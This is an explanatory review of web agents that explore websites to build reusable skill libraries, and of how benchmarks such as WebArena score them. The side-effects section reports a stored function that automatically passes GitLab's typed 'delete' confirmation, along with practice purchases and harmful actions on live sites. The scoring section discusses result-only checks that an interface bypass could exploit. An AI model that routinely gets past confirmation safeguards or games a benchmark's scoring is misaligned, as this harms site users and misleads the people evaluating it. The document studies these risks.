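# Web Agents That Write Their Own APIs and Skill Libraries by Exploring Websites

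## How web agents act on a site and what they can store

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites by choosing actions in a browser. A user asks it in ordinary language to do something, such as find a product or change an account setting, and the agent works through the site's pages until it has an answer or has made the change. It usually uses the same graphical user interface (GUI) as a human visitor, meaning the visible page with its buttons, fields and menus.

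Most web agents keep nothing from a finished task. When a similar task comes up, the agent plans the whole sequence of actions again and can make new mistakes (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *WebXSkill*). Several research groups have therefore built agents that store reusable procedures for a site, called skills. The agents in *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) and *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), for example, explore a site in advance and write callable functions for it.

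### The loop of observation and action

At each step the agent receives an observation of the page and chooses one action, which the browser carries out. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this loop for a test environment that much of the field still uses. The site is in some state sₜ, which includes the contents of its databases. The agent chooses an action aₜ based on the user's intent, the current observation oₜ, and all earlier actions and observations. A transition function T, fixed by the site's code, then gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The observation covers only part of the state, because the agent sees the page but not the database behind it. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit, which was 30 in the *WebXSkill* experiments and is 50 in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026).

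An observation normally contains the page address, the list of open tabs and the content of the current page, which can take several forms. When a browser loads a page, it turns the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree with a node for every element, attribute and piece of text. From the DOM it derives the accessibility tree, which screen readers and other assistive technologies use. Each object in this tree has a name, a description, a role and a state, according to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*. The accessibility tree omits much of the DOM's detail, so a language model has less to read.

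A dropdown menu shows how HTML differs from the accessibility tree. In HTML, a "select" tag defines the menu and a nested "option" tag defines each choice (Kim, Kim and colleagues, *Web$hell*, 2026). Text explaining what the choices mean, such as "clothing size", may be in a separate "label" tag. The accessibility tree typically combines these pieces into one object with the role of a combo box and the name "clothing size".

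Agents can also work from screenshots. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) draws a numbered box around every element a user could operate, so the model can refer to a button by its number. Numbering also works with text. If the accessibility tree lists an "Add to Cart" button as element 1582, the agent issues a click on 1582.

Clicks of this kind are primitive actions, meaning basic browser operations. The WebArena list also includes hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, managing tabs, going back or forward, and opening a given address. Because opening an address is on the list, an agent is allowed to edit a page's address directly, even if this saves it several clicks.

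### One search, eight steps or one call

Prabhu and colleagues illustrate the cost of primitive actions with a search for the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site. An agent without skills has to find the search box, enter the query, open the menus, pick a category, choose a sort order and scan the results. Prabhu and colleagues put the total at eight or more interface steps. An agent with a suitable stored function makes one call:

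`search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`

Replacing several steps with a single call could help because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose each of eight steps succeeds 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the attempt. All eight then succeed with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With twenty steps, the probability falls to about 36%. A single call that worked 95% of the time would cut the failure rate on the eight-step kayak search from about 34% to 5%.

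These assumptions overstate the function's advantage. Real agents often notice a missed click in the next observation and try again, so errors compound less than the calculation implies. The function can also fail, and it improves on the eight steps only if it works more often than they do together. Some of its failures may be harder to catch, because a results page in the wrong order looks much like one in the right order. After the call, the agent must still look through the listings and decide which cheap item is actually a blue kayak.

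Long procedures can also fail simply because the agent runs out of steps. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to count one user's commits (saved code changes) in a project on GitLab, a software development platform. The agent logged in, found the list of commits and scrolled. Other people's commits filled the top of the list, and after 15 steps the agent gave up and answered zero. A second agent fetched the list from the server and counted the user's commits with three lines of Python.

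### Four forms of stored shortcut

The kayak call specifies the agent's goal but not what happens when the call runs. The table lists four forms this kind of shortcut can take, ordered from the one that uses the most of the visible page to the one that uses the least.

| Form | What the agent would store for the kayak search | What happens on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Text workflow | Written advice: enter the item in the search box, choose the category, sort by price | The agent reads the advice and performs every step itself |
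| Script that operates the page | Code that fills in the search box and selects the category and sort order | The browser runs through the controls without a fresh decision by the model at each one |
| Changed URL | An address pattern with slots for the query, category and sort order | The browser opens the results page at once and skips the search controls |
| Direct request | A message to the site's server that contains the search terms | No page needs to open, and the server returns data |

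A text workflow tolerates site changes best of the four. If a redesign moves the search box, the agent can look for it in its new place. But the agent still has to translate each instruction into a click or an entry, and it can make a mistake each time. The workflow may prevent some planning errors, but the agent still has to take all eight steps of the kayak search. Agent Workflow Memory, a system from 2024, stores skills in this form.

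Scripts remove the step-by-step decisions. One function in *SkillWeaver* identifies pills on Drugs.com by opening the identification page, accepting the terms, filling in the imprint, colour and shape, and clicking the search button. Zheng and colleagues call such functions APIs, short for application programming interfaces. The term covers any set of operations that a program can call, but many readers will think of requests to a server. The functions in *SkillWeaver* are Python code that drives a browser, and the pill function uses the same controls as a human visitor.

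This dependence on the controls is also the main weakness of scripts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, calls the problem "UI fragility". Sites change often, and a script that looks for a particular element breaks when that element moves. A script can also break when several elements match its description. The usage log of the pill function records that more than one element matched "Search", so the function needed a more specific rule for finding the button. Wang and colleagues add that agents often cannot inspect the code they call, so they have little information to work with when a script stops halfway. For this reason, the skills in *WebXSkill* pair a program with written guidance for each step.

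Many sites put the search terms, filters and sort order in the URL of the results page, so a program that knows the pattern can write the URL itself and open the page that the menus would have led to. Replacing a series of interface steps in this way is called URL promotion. If one setting in the URL is wrong, the site may ignore it and show an unsorted list.

An agent can send requests directly to a site's server instead of operating the page's controls. Some sites publish an API for this, but coverage varies. Song and colleagues counted 988 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) for WebArena's copy of GitLab and only 31 for its imitation of Reddit. Modern pages also send requests without public documentation to their own servers as visitors use the site, and a program can record these and send similar ones later. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes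 a system that does this. Across 94 web domains, requests the system had already learned took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for browser automation. The comparison covers only information retrieval, and Tham works for Unbrowse, the company behind the system.

Some tasks are harder to do through direct requests than through the browser interface. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a task in which an administrator's account had to impersonate another user. An agent that sent requests directly found what looked like the right endpoint and received a success code, but the switch never took effect because it depended on cookies in the browser session. A web agent needed only two clicks, though its overall success rate on this group of tasks was no higher.

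A skill can combine several of these forms. For example, a WALT function may open a URL, click a button and then hand an awkward step, such as a file upload, back to a language model. The order in the table therefore applies to the parts of a skill as well as to the whole skill.

### The skill library

Agents with many skills usually store them in a skill library and retrieve the right one when they need it. The idea goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which presented an agent for the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation, wrote a program for it, ran the program in the game and used error messages to revise it. The program entered the library only if a second instance of GPT-4 judged that the task had succeeded. The system indexed each program by a numerical representation of its description and, for a new task,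 retrieved the five programs whose descriptions fitted best. New programs could call old ones.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the library would help in a new world, where the agent started with an empty inventory and had four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it completed every task in all three trials, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without it, the agent averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one trial. Three trials per task is a small sample, but the agent needed fewer rounds on average with the library on all four tasks.

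Web agents adopted the skill library and usually keep a separate one for each site. The Minecraft agent controlled the game through code from the start and never used the screen, so its programs did not replace any clicks. A website, by contrast, has a visible interface, and the standard tests of web agents were developed around it.

### How the standard tests keep score

WebArena contains 812 tasks written from 241 templates. The sites include a shop, a discussion forum, a copy of GitLab and a system for managing an online store, with a map and a copy of Wikipedia as aids. Researchers run all of them on their own machines, which avoids the robot checks and changing content of the live web and lets them reset every site to the same starting point.

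In some tasks, the agent must find information, and a checker compares its answer with a reference. Depending on the task, the answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning as judged by a language model. In other tasks, the agent must reach a page or change something on the site. For example, if the agent is told to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York, the checker opens the newest post and looks for the right forum in its address and the right words in its text.

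VisualWebArena applies the same approach to 910 tasks that require an agent to understand images. It reuses the shop and the forum and adds a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, where the kayak search takes place. About a quarter of the tasks include a picture in the instruction. In one of these, the agent must find something like the shirt in a photograph and add it to a wish list, and the checker uses a vision model to test whether the item on the list is a green polo shirt.

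When WebArena appeared in 2023, the best agent completed 14.41% of its tasks, while human testers completed 78.24% of a sample. That gap no longer reflects current agents. WebArena-Pro, a successor with 300 tasks on 20 sites, appeared in November 2026, and the two best agents completed 62.3% of its tasks.

These tests mostly don't score the route an agent takes. Some earlier tests compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalised agents that reached the goal another way. Zhou and colleagues wanted to accept every valid path, so they checked the result. Quite different methods therefore get the same kind of score, which doesn't show whether an agent used the site's pages. When Song and colleagues ran three agents on WebArena tasks, the one that only browsed scored 14.8%, the one that only called APIs scored 29.2%, and the one that did both scored 38.9%.

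There are partial exceptions. When the task is to show the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the WebArena checker requires the browser to end at a particular address. An agent can pass by typing the address or clicking through the menus, but it fails if it fetches the same list by direct request and never opens the page.

*WebArena Verified*, a later revision of WebArena, audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and added verification of the site's back-end state. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page, its scoring uses the agent's final response and, typically for tasks that involve navigating or changing a site, the network traffic. Tasks that only retrieve information may have no traffic check, so the scoring may still not examine how the agent found the answer.

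WebArena-Pro goes further by including some required actions in its criteria. In one task, the agent must have viewed a chat history and typed the name of a new file, and the file must exist with the right content. A task counts as a success only if every criterion is met. But Kerboua and colleagues also wanted to recognise correct solutions they had not anticipated, and a language model makes the final decision when simpler checks are inconclusive. The result for an agent that created the file by direct request may depend on how that model interprets "typed". In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which examines a smaller version of WebArena, reviewers keep the original score and separately assess the trajectory, the record of the agent's observations and actions.

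When a test scores only the result, an agent can earn full marks through an interface bypass, a route that skips the visible controls meant to lead to that result. If the agent stores the bypass for reuse, when is it a learned skill, and when is it a private channel, meaning a route that avoids what the test was meant to exercise and that neither the visible interface nor the published API offers?

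## Exploring a site and choosing what to automate

Building a skill library starts with deciding which procedures are worth storing. SkillWeaver has a language model propose tasks and practise them. WALT surveys a site's menus and forms and lists the functions it finds. Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction and WebXSkill extract skills from records of tasks an agent has already attempted.

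### Practising self-proposed tasks

Before SkillWeaver, Zhou, Yang and colleagues' *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (2024) had one model propose tasks, a second attempt them on websites and a third judge the results from the final screenshots. They argued that models are better at proposing common tasks and checking the results than at doing the tasks, since checking that a product is in the shopping cart is easier than finding it and putting it there. The proposer needed some context because a model that knows nothing about a site may propose tasks that are impossible there. The name was enough for a famous site such as Amazon, but the proposer also needed screenshots for WebArena's self-hosted sites. PAE used the attempts to retrain the agent's model and did not build a skill library.

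SkillWeaver uses self-proposed practice to fill a library. In each round of proposals, the model receives a screenshot of the current page, the site's name, the URL, the accessibility tree, the skills proposed so far and any notes from earlier rounds. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues published then takes it through four steps:

1. Write a list of shortcuts that users of the site might realistically want.
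2. Rate the usefulness of each from 1 (trivial or uncommon) to 5 (difficult and frequent).
3. List the steps each shortcut would replace, and count the clicks and typed entries.
4. Add the two numbers and choose the shortcut with the highest total.

The prompt excludes single clicks and favours skills that create, change or filter data. Its scoring rule also favours long procedures, because usefulness is capped at 5 while the click count has no upper limit. A shortcut rated 2 that replaces nine clicks scores 11, while one rated 5 that replaces four scores 9. This tends to work against the stated aim of proposing short skills, which the agent is more likely to complete. The usefulness rating and click count are both guesses, since the model has not yet tried the task.

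The model proposes three types of task. Procedural tasks carry out a multi-step process, such as the pill search on Drugs.com. Navigational tasks lead to a part of the site, such as the customer reviews in a store's management system, and help the agent learn the site's layout. Information-seeking tasks collect data from a page, such as every commit in a code repository, which the agent writes code to extract. The model proposes procedural and navigational tasks from a starting page. After completing one, it can propose an information-seeking task on the page where it ended up.

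Zheng and colleagues designed the process to move from simple skills to composed ones. New skills can call skills from earlier rounds. After enough rounds, SkillWeaver produced a function that applies several search filters. It calls one older function to close an overlay and two others to narrow the results. The agents of early 2025 could not handle some compositions. One proposed skill had to find several specific vehicles and request a quote for each, which required more planning and backtracking than the agent could manage.

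The agent explores each site for 160 iterations using GPT-4o. In each iteration, it either attempts a proposed skill or tests an existing one, so it makes fewer than 160 new proposals. It may take up to ten steps per iteration, the same limit as on the test tasks. Exploring a site therefore takes very roughly as much computation as attempting 160 test tasks, and the main WebArena sites have between 106 and 187 tasks each.

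SkillWeaver needs no example tasks or knowledge of what users will later ask, but it did get some help from people. Its prompt includes instructions to avoid a reporting tab in the shop software and the community features of OpenStreetMap, both of which are specific to the test sites.

### Listing the functions a site already has

WALT explores the site before choosing what to automate. An agent that is already logged in visits the main sections, hovers over dropdowns, opens menus, and considers what a typical user would want to do in each place. The discovery prompt published by Prabhu and colleagues gives priority to searching and filtering, creating and editing content, communicating with others, and organising items, for example in lists of favourites. The list the agent writes after exploring should contain at least 10 to 20 varied functions, and only ones it has seen working.

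Each candidate consists of a start URL, the relevant page elements and a goal. The agent may give only URLs it has visited. For the kayak search, the URL would be the classifieds search page. The elements would be the search box, the category menu with its options and the sort menu. The goal would be to search listings by any keyword, category and sort order the user supplies. WALT then demonstrates each candidate and turns it into a function.

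Prabhu and colleagues object to both main alternatives. They argue that skills mined from successful attempts only record what an agent can already do, and that skills an agent imagines are often "unintuitive, overly specific, or irrelevant". A site's designers have already decided which operations visitors need and built controls for them. For instance, the search form on the classifieds site works for every listing and shows which categories exist, so a function built around that form covers the same range.

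This argument overstates the contrast with SkillWeaver. SkillWeaver's pill function also operates a form that the site's designers built, and WALT's list also depends on a model's prediction of what users want. The two systems differ more clearly in how much of the site the model has seen when it chooses. WALT makes one list after its tour and tries to avoid overlaps, while SkillWeaver picks one skill at a time from the page in front of it.

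There is little direct evidence about which method chooses skills better. WebXSkill (Wang et al.) ran both libraries inside the same agent. With GPT-5, the agent completed 62.3% of 154 WebArena tasks using WALT's functions and 59.7% using SkillWeaver's, a difference of four tasks. The two systems also write their functions differently, so this small gap may be unrelated to which skills they chose.

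Prabhu and colleagues compared the functions WALT discovers with ones chosen by people. On the classifieds site, they demonstrated a set of functions by hand and gave the agent these instead of the ones it had found. With GPT-5-mini and the rest of the setup unchanged, the agent completed 57.5% of tasks without functions, 61.5% with the discovered ones and 66.0% with the hand-demonstrated ones. Automatic discovery therefore produced about half of the gain that hand demonstration did. The paper reports a smaller gap, 64.1% against 66.0%, but the agent that scored 64.1% also had a better page parser and an external checker. With the same setup, the gap is 4.5 points, or about ten of 234 tasks, so it is only a rough estimate.

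A task can fail because a function is missing from the list. In one failed task, the agent had to find the most expensive boat pictured on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. WALT had no function for ratings, and the agent could not reliably give the rating by other means.

### Mining skills from recorded attempts

Mining starts from trajectories, so what can enter the library depends on the tasks someone has already given an agent. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) can mine trajectories in two ways. In its offline mode, it puts all the annotated examples for a site into one prompt and has a model extract the routines they share. The library is then complete before testing starts.

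WebArena has no such examples, so the system learns online, from the test tasks as they arrive. The agent attempts a task, and a second model judges whether it succeeded. If so, a model extracts routines from the trajectory and adds them to memory before the next task begins. Each routine is meant to cover less than the whole task and use general names in place of specific values. For example, a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered would yield the routine "search for a product", with a slot for the product's name. Later routines can build on earlier ones. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name and then used those steps in a routine for looking up a place's zip code.

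Agent Skill Induction follows the same online loop but stores programs. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) argues that exploring in advance takes a lot of extra computation and may yield skills that don't match what users later ask for. An agent that learns from real requests at least learns procedures that someone has needed.

However, the agent learns skills only from attempts that an evaluator judges successful. On the WebArena shop, which has 187 tasks, the evaluator accepted 70 attempts by Agent Workflow Memory and 58 by Agent Skill Induction. The remaining tasks contributed nothing, though they probably include many where a skill would have helped most. The evaluator is a language model, so it may also accept failed attempts, from which the agent may learn faulty procedures.

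Online learning also depends on the order of tasks, and the first task of any kind gets no help from earlier ones. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, add that if the agent works on tasks in parallel, it can't use what it learns from one task on the next. Whether learning from test tasks is fair to other agents is a question for the results section.

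WebXSkill mines skills from synthetic runs, in which an agent attempts program-generated tasks instead of the test tasks. Wang and colleagues used 2,500 such tasks for the WebArena sites and 600 for WebVoyager, a test on live websites. They also mine failed runs, because an agent that never finished an order may still have searched for the product correctly. A model picks out sequences of three to six actions and compares each with the existing library. If a stored skill already serves the same goal, the model updates it when the new version is better and otherwise skips the sequence.

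This method still depends on exploring websites, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid that. The exploration happens earlier, when SynthAgent, the separate program that supplied the runs, explores the target sites to make up its tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the library has the same gaps as the synthetic runs. More runs reduce these gaps. Going from a quarter of the WebArena runs to all of them raised the number of skills from 105 to 591, and the share of test tasks in which the agent used any skill from 26.6% to 70.8%.

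### When exploring in advance pays off

Exploration and synthetic runs require work before the first user arrives, while online mining adds work to every task. Hajimiri and colleagues note that work done in advance can be spread over many later uses if the agent keeps returning to a stable site. This advantage disappears if the agent rarely visits the site, or if the site changes between exploration and use.

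Let C be the compute used to explore a site and s the compute saved on each later task, both measured in ordinary task attempts. Exploration breaks even after C/s tasks. For example, if exploring uses as much compute as 160 attempts and skills save 15% of each later one, the break-even point is 160/0.15, or about 1,070 tasks. An agent might do that many tasks within days on a busy company tool, but probably never would on a travel site for one person. This calculation leaves out success rates, and an agent that also succeeds more often could justify the exploration sooner.

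### Missed functions and narrow skills

Even long exploration leaves parts of a site unseen. In *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct functions that appeared during 2,000 agent actions on a copy of GitLab and compared the totals with what people found in an hour. Their best agent reached up to 77.2% of the human total when it could read the page's structure and 59.0% when it had only the screen. Functions counted even if the agent never tried them, so the share it could turn into skills is presumably lower. The human benchmark came from just three people. The study didn't test SkillWeaver or WALT, but its step budget is close to SkillWeaver's maximum of 1,600.

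Agents may explore live sites even less thoroughly. *WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that maps sites systematically, without imagined tasks. The agent explored WebArena's five sites to a depth of three but stopped at a depth of one on 136 live sites, to cover them all in the available time. A depth of one is enough to find most entry points, but the map would leave out functions deeper in the site. An agent can also miss functions because of the format in which it observes a page. Zheng and colleagues report that some sites do not produce a usable accessibility tree, which is SkillWeaver's main text description of a page.

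Other skills enter the library but are too narrow to be of much use. Agent Workflow Memory stored one for finding "gaming accessories" within a date range, although nearly the same steps would find any product. Another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, so it is a poor guide for adding a product to the cart. Wang and colleagues collected these examples and found that executable skills had clearer boundaries than these text workflows. Instructions alone did not prevent the problem, since the prompt for the text workflows had explicitly asked for general names and small routines.

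A self-proposed task can also be too vague to practise. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, point out that such tasks often have several valid answers, which makes attempts hard to judge. Their system writes a short program for each task and runs it against the site's database to check that the task is possible. Human reviewers still found that one in ten tasks could not be carried out as described.

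These processes produce very different libraries. The table shows Wang and colleagues' comparison of them on WebArena. WebXSkill's total comes to an average of about 118 skills for each of the five sites.

| Library | Skills per site | Page operations per skill | Share of skills the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 87.6 | 1.6 | 8.2% |
| WALT | 8.2 | 4.5 | 22.0% |
| WebXSkill | about 118 | 3.8 | 12.9% |

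More than 60% of SkillWeaver's skills retrieve information, and many only read values from a page, which explains the low number of operations. The agent used about seven of SkillWeaver's skills per site, compared with about two of WALT's and 15 of WebXSkill's. These low shares are weak evidence for the complaint that agents imagine irrelevant skills, because the test had only about 30 tasks per site, too few to use 88 different skills, however well chosen.

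### Side effects on live sites

An agent practises a skill by performing it on the website. SkillWeaver learned a function called `express_checkout` by completing a purchase, and the function's usage log records the order number. Another function deletes merged branches (finished lines of work) from a GitLab project. GitLab asks users to type "delete" to confirm, and the agent learned to do so, so the stored function now passes this safeguard automatically. Both happened on WebArena's copies of websites, which researchers can reset. On a live site, the purchase would have spent money and the deletion would have changed somebody's project.

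WALT's focus on creating, editing and deleting content raises the same problem. It sometimes needed up to four attempts to produce a working function, such as the one for commenting on GitLab issues. On a public project, people following an issue could have seen several test comments. Prabhu and colleagues tested WALT only on simulated sites.

*WebGuard* (2025) is a dataset of 4,939 actions from 193 websites, labelled by risk. It classes page navigation as safe and actions with minor consequences as low-risk. High-risk actions, such as booking a test drive, can have a substantial effect and are often irreversible. *WebGuard* warns that agents tend to concentrate on finishing the task and may not foresee such effects. They can also click the wrong element, so even a harmless plan could cause harm.

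SkillWeaver did explore live sites, using four of them for a test with 57 tasks. Its standard prompt already tells the model not to touch logins or user accounts. For live sites, Zheng and colleagues added instructions to avoid actions with possible side effects, such as creating accounts or interacting with human users. During the evaluation, they noticed that the agents could produce harmful actions, and they checked every action by hand before it ran. They describe this check only for the evaluation, so exploration may have relied on the instructions alone. Such instructions work only if the model can recognise a side effect in advance, and *WebGuard* gives reason to doubt that it can. Checking every action by hand is more dependable but would be hard to keep up over 160 iterations on each of many sites.

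Avoiding risky actions also limits what an agent can learn. SkillWeaver's prompt tells the agent to favour skills that create or change data, but the live-site instructions discourage those skills. A library built on a live site is therefore likely to contain mostly skills for searching and reading. Wang and colleagues accepted a similar limit when they tried Agent Skill Induction on live sites. They chose only information-seeking tasks, ruled out purchases and password changes, and excluded administrative and software development sites.

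Site owners may not allow agents to explore their sites. Chae and colleagues note that an agent's actions can affect other users or break a platform's rules, and that CAPTCHAs and similar defences may block the agent. They propose exploring a copy of the site instead. A coding agent uses screenshots to rebuild the pages, the program behind them and a database that researchers can reset. Each of the 149 copies they made took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost an average of $3.60.

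Chae and colleagues use the copies to train models, and the models can apply the general habits they learn to the real site. Stored functions would be harder to transfer because they depend on particular buttons and addresses. There is no reason to expect a copy made from screenshots to share the original's internal addresses, and some of its functions may not work. When reviewers tried a sample of the copies, search worked in 81% of cases.

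## Turning recorded steps into text workflows and functions

An agent can't reuse a trajectory without editing it. Suppose an agent has found a pair of headphones in WebArena's shop. The trajectory contains every page the agent saw, its reasoning, any failed clicks and the search words "sony bluetooth headphones". A reusable skill needs only the few actions that would find any product, with a slot for the search words. Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction, SkillWeaver and WebXSkill all use a language model to do this editing, but they store the result in different forms.

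### Text workflows

A skill in Agent Workflow Memory consists of a series of steps and a short description of their goal. Each step can include a description of the current page, the reason for the next action, and the action. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked who placed order 0130 in an online store. The agent clicked the link to the orders page, scrolled to the order and reported the name Emma Lopez. The workflow leaves out the name and replaces the order number with the variable `{id}`, so it describes how to find any order.

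Besides general names, the prompt for writing workflows asks for at least two steps in each workflow and no overlap between workflows.

This abstraction may matter less than it seems. Wang and colleagues also tried simple rules that kept one trajectory for each distinct sequence of action types (click, click, type, for example) and deleted invalid steps. The rules did not generalise the examples or cut them into smaller routines. The agent still completed 35.6% of WebArena tasks with these examples, compared with 35.5% with the model's workflows, though it needed slightly fewer steps with the workflows (5.9 against 6.3). However, the rules removed near-duplicates using WebArena's task templates, which an agent on an ordinary website would not have.

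The finished text goes into the agent's memory, which Wang and colleagues usually implement as part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. If L is the language model, q the user's instruction, o the current observation, M the original memory and W the set of workflows, the agent's next action is

a = L(q, M + W, o).

The workflows change what the agent reads but add nothing to the list of actions it can take.

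Some workflows contain details that do not carry over to other pages. Wang and colleagues reproduce three workflows for the shop that enter the search terms into elements 621, 565 and 473. These numbers come from particular observations of a page, so an agent that copied one could type into the wrong element. Each action has a comment, such as "Enter the product name in the search box", which helps the agent find the right element.

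Adding more of the original page does not necessarily solve this problem. Wang and colleagues tested workflows on Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on real websites, using GPT-3.5, an old model. The agent got 34.6% of steps right when the workflows described each page in words, 33.8% when they contained excerpts of its HTML, and 32.9% when they contained both. In 47% of cases, the program that selected the excerpts left out all the correct elements.

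### Programs in the action space

Agent Skill Induction cleans a trajectory before turning it into code. It deletes steps that caused errors and has a model shorten the agent's reasoning to one sentence per step, which cuts the reasoning's average length from 87.9 tokens (words or parts of words) to 13.4. A model then writes one or more Python functions. The prompt limits each function to five steps and specifies simple inputs, such as a piece of text or a list. It also forbids code that catches errors, so a failed action inside a function can't go unnoticed.

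For the headphones, the agent can make this call:

`search_product('595', 'sony bluetooth headphones')`

The function clicks element 595, types the words and presses Enter. The agent supplies the search box's number, so it has to find the box on the current page before calling the function. The function can therefore still work after a redesign moves the box. However, the agent can supply numbers only for elements it can already see. If a later step needs a button on another page, the function has to identify that button another way.

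In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent had to count a store's reviews that contained the word "satisfied". It clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", typed the word into a search box, clicked "Search" and answered "2". The model turned the first two clicks into `open_marketing_reviews()`, which needs no inputs because the links stay the same on this site. It turned the search into `search_reviews`, which takes the search box, the button and the search term as inputs. Neither function includes the answer, because the agent has to read it from the results.

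Functions that pass a test join the action space, the set of actions the agent can choose from. In the next task, the agent can choose `search_product` in the same way as a click. When Wang and colleagues instead put programs in the agent's memory for it to read, the agent often tried to call them and failed, because they were not in its action space.

### SkillWeaver's browser functions

SkillWeaver also writes Python functions, but its functions themselves find the page elements. They use Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, to operate the page's controls. Zheng and colleagues call these functions APIs, although they are not server requests.

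Once a model has judged a practice run successful, SkillWeaver converts each state and action into text. Each entry contains the page's address and accessibility tree, the agent's reasoning, the code it ran, and any output or errors. A model uses these entries to write a general function. A program then scans the code for common mistakes, and the model writes the function again if the program finds any.

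The prompt sets several rules for this code. The function must begin by opening a particular page, so that it can run from whatever page the agent is on. Its inputs should make sense to a person, such as a product's name instead of an internal ID. The function should also ignore numbers that change, so that a button labelled "See reviews (194)" still matches when the count is 12.

Each function begins with a docstring, a block of documentation that Python does not execute. It describes the function, the conditions it needs and what happened in earlier runs. The pill-identification function for Drugs.com works as follows:

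1. The opening line, `identify_pill(page, imprint, color=None, shape=None)`, names the function and its inputs. The browser page and the imprint (the characters stamped on the pill) are required, while colour and shape are optional.
2. The docstring explains each input and summarises the steps.
3. A usage log in the docstring records earlier runs. One run submitted a white, oval pill with the imprint "93 5510". Other entries record the ambiguous "Search" button and its repair.
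4. The first browser command opens the pill-identification page by its address.
5. The next command finds the link named "Agree and Continue" and clicks it.
6. The function types the imprint into a text box.
7. It selects the colour and shape from menus in a group labelled "Color and shape (optional)".
8. It finds the search button by its class names and an attribute in the HTML, then clicks it.

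The function ends with this click and does not return a drug name, so the agent has to read the results page and decide which pill matches.

Every command depends on an assumption about the site. If Drugs.com stopped asking returning visitors to accept its terms, the function would wait for a link that never appeared and stop before reaching the form. The repaired search command no longer depends on the word "Search", but it depends on class names, which developers can change without altering anything a visitor sees. SkillWeaver discourages finding elements by class name in the agent's practice code and recommends using their roles and names in the accessibility tree instead.

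Conditions in the docstring can prevent some failed calls. For example, the checkout function's docstring includes a warning that the cart must already contain items, and the docstring of the function that deletes GitLab branches includes the assumption that the user is logged in. Before a task, SkillWeaver selects functions that look relevant and removes those whose conditions do not hold. The agent then sees each remaining function's opening line and docstring, but not its code. The agent already writes a few lines of Python for every step, so it can call stored functions in that code.

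### Functions that call earlier functions

On Cars.com, SkillWeaver's `apply_multiple_filters` function opens the shopping page, then calls `close_overlays`, `filter_cars_by_make_and_model` and `refine_search_by_distance_and_zip` in that order. It then sets the maximum price itself and clicks the search button.

If `close_overlays` can't close a new kind of overlay, every function that calls it may fail, but one repair to `close_overlays` fixes them all. In Agent Workflow Memory, by contrast, the text workflow for finding a zip code repeats the steps for finding a place, so correcting one workflow leaves the other unchanged.

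The Cars.com function might keep running after some faults. For example, if it can't find the price menu, it prints "Price selector not found" and continues with the search. The results could then include cars above the user's price limit. The agent receives printed messages along with the new page, so it could notice the problem.

An agent can also combine functions by calling them one after another. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, counted how often this happened on WebArena:

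| Library | Tasks on which the agent used two or more functions | Success on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WALT | 18% | 32.1% |
| SkillWeaver | 25% | 27.5% |
| Human-written server APIs | 52% | 41.2% |

Lou and colleagues conclude that the human-written APIs combine better than model-written functions. The figures are only weak evidence for this, because the agents chose when to combine functions, and the tasks on which they did so may have differed in difficulty.

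### Programs with written guidance

WebXSkill stores each skill as a structured record instead of ordinary Python code. The record contains a name, a description, a pattern for matching page addresses, a list of inputs and a series of browser actions. Each action has its own sentence of guidance. The skill for searching WebArena's shop has three steps:

| Guidance for the agent | Action for the program |
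|---|---|
| Focus the main search box | Click the input element with the ID "search" |
| Type the query and clear any old text | Enter the value of `{{query}}` |
| Submit the search | Click the button labelled "Search" |

A developer can let the agent use this record in one of two modes. In grounded mode, the skill appears among the agent's actions as a function whose description includes its steps and guidance. When the agent calls the function, a program finds each element on the current page and performs all the actions. If the call fails, the agent is instructed to continue with primitive actions instead of repeatedly retrying.

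In guided mode, the agent performs these actions, not the program. It chooses a skill from a list and receives the instructions at the next step. It follows them by clicking and typing, changing the plan where necessary, and closes the skill when it has finished.

Wang and colleagues describe one example of each mode. In grounded mode, an agent had to announce a virtual Harry Potter meetup on WebArena's forum. Its first call failed because the inputs were misformatted. The second call opened the form, chose the books forum, filled in the post and submitted it. The agent finished in three steps, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate the task would normally take eight to ten.

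In the guided example, the agent had to change the shipping address on an order. It followed the skill's instructions for the street, city and zip code and saved the form. The skill did not cover the state menu, so the state was still wrong. The agent noticed this and reopened the form to select New York. An agent in grounded mode could have made the same correction after the skill finished, but an agent in guided mode could also have spotted the missing step before saving.

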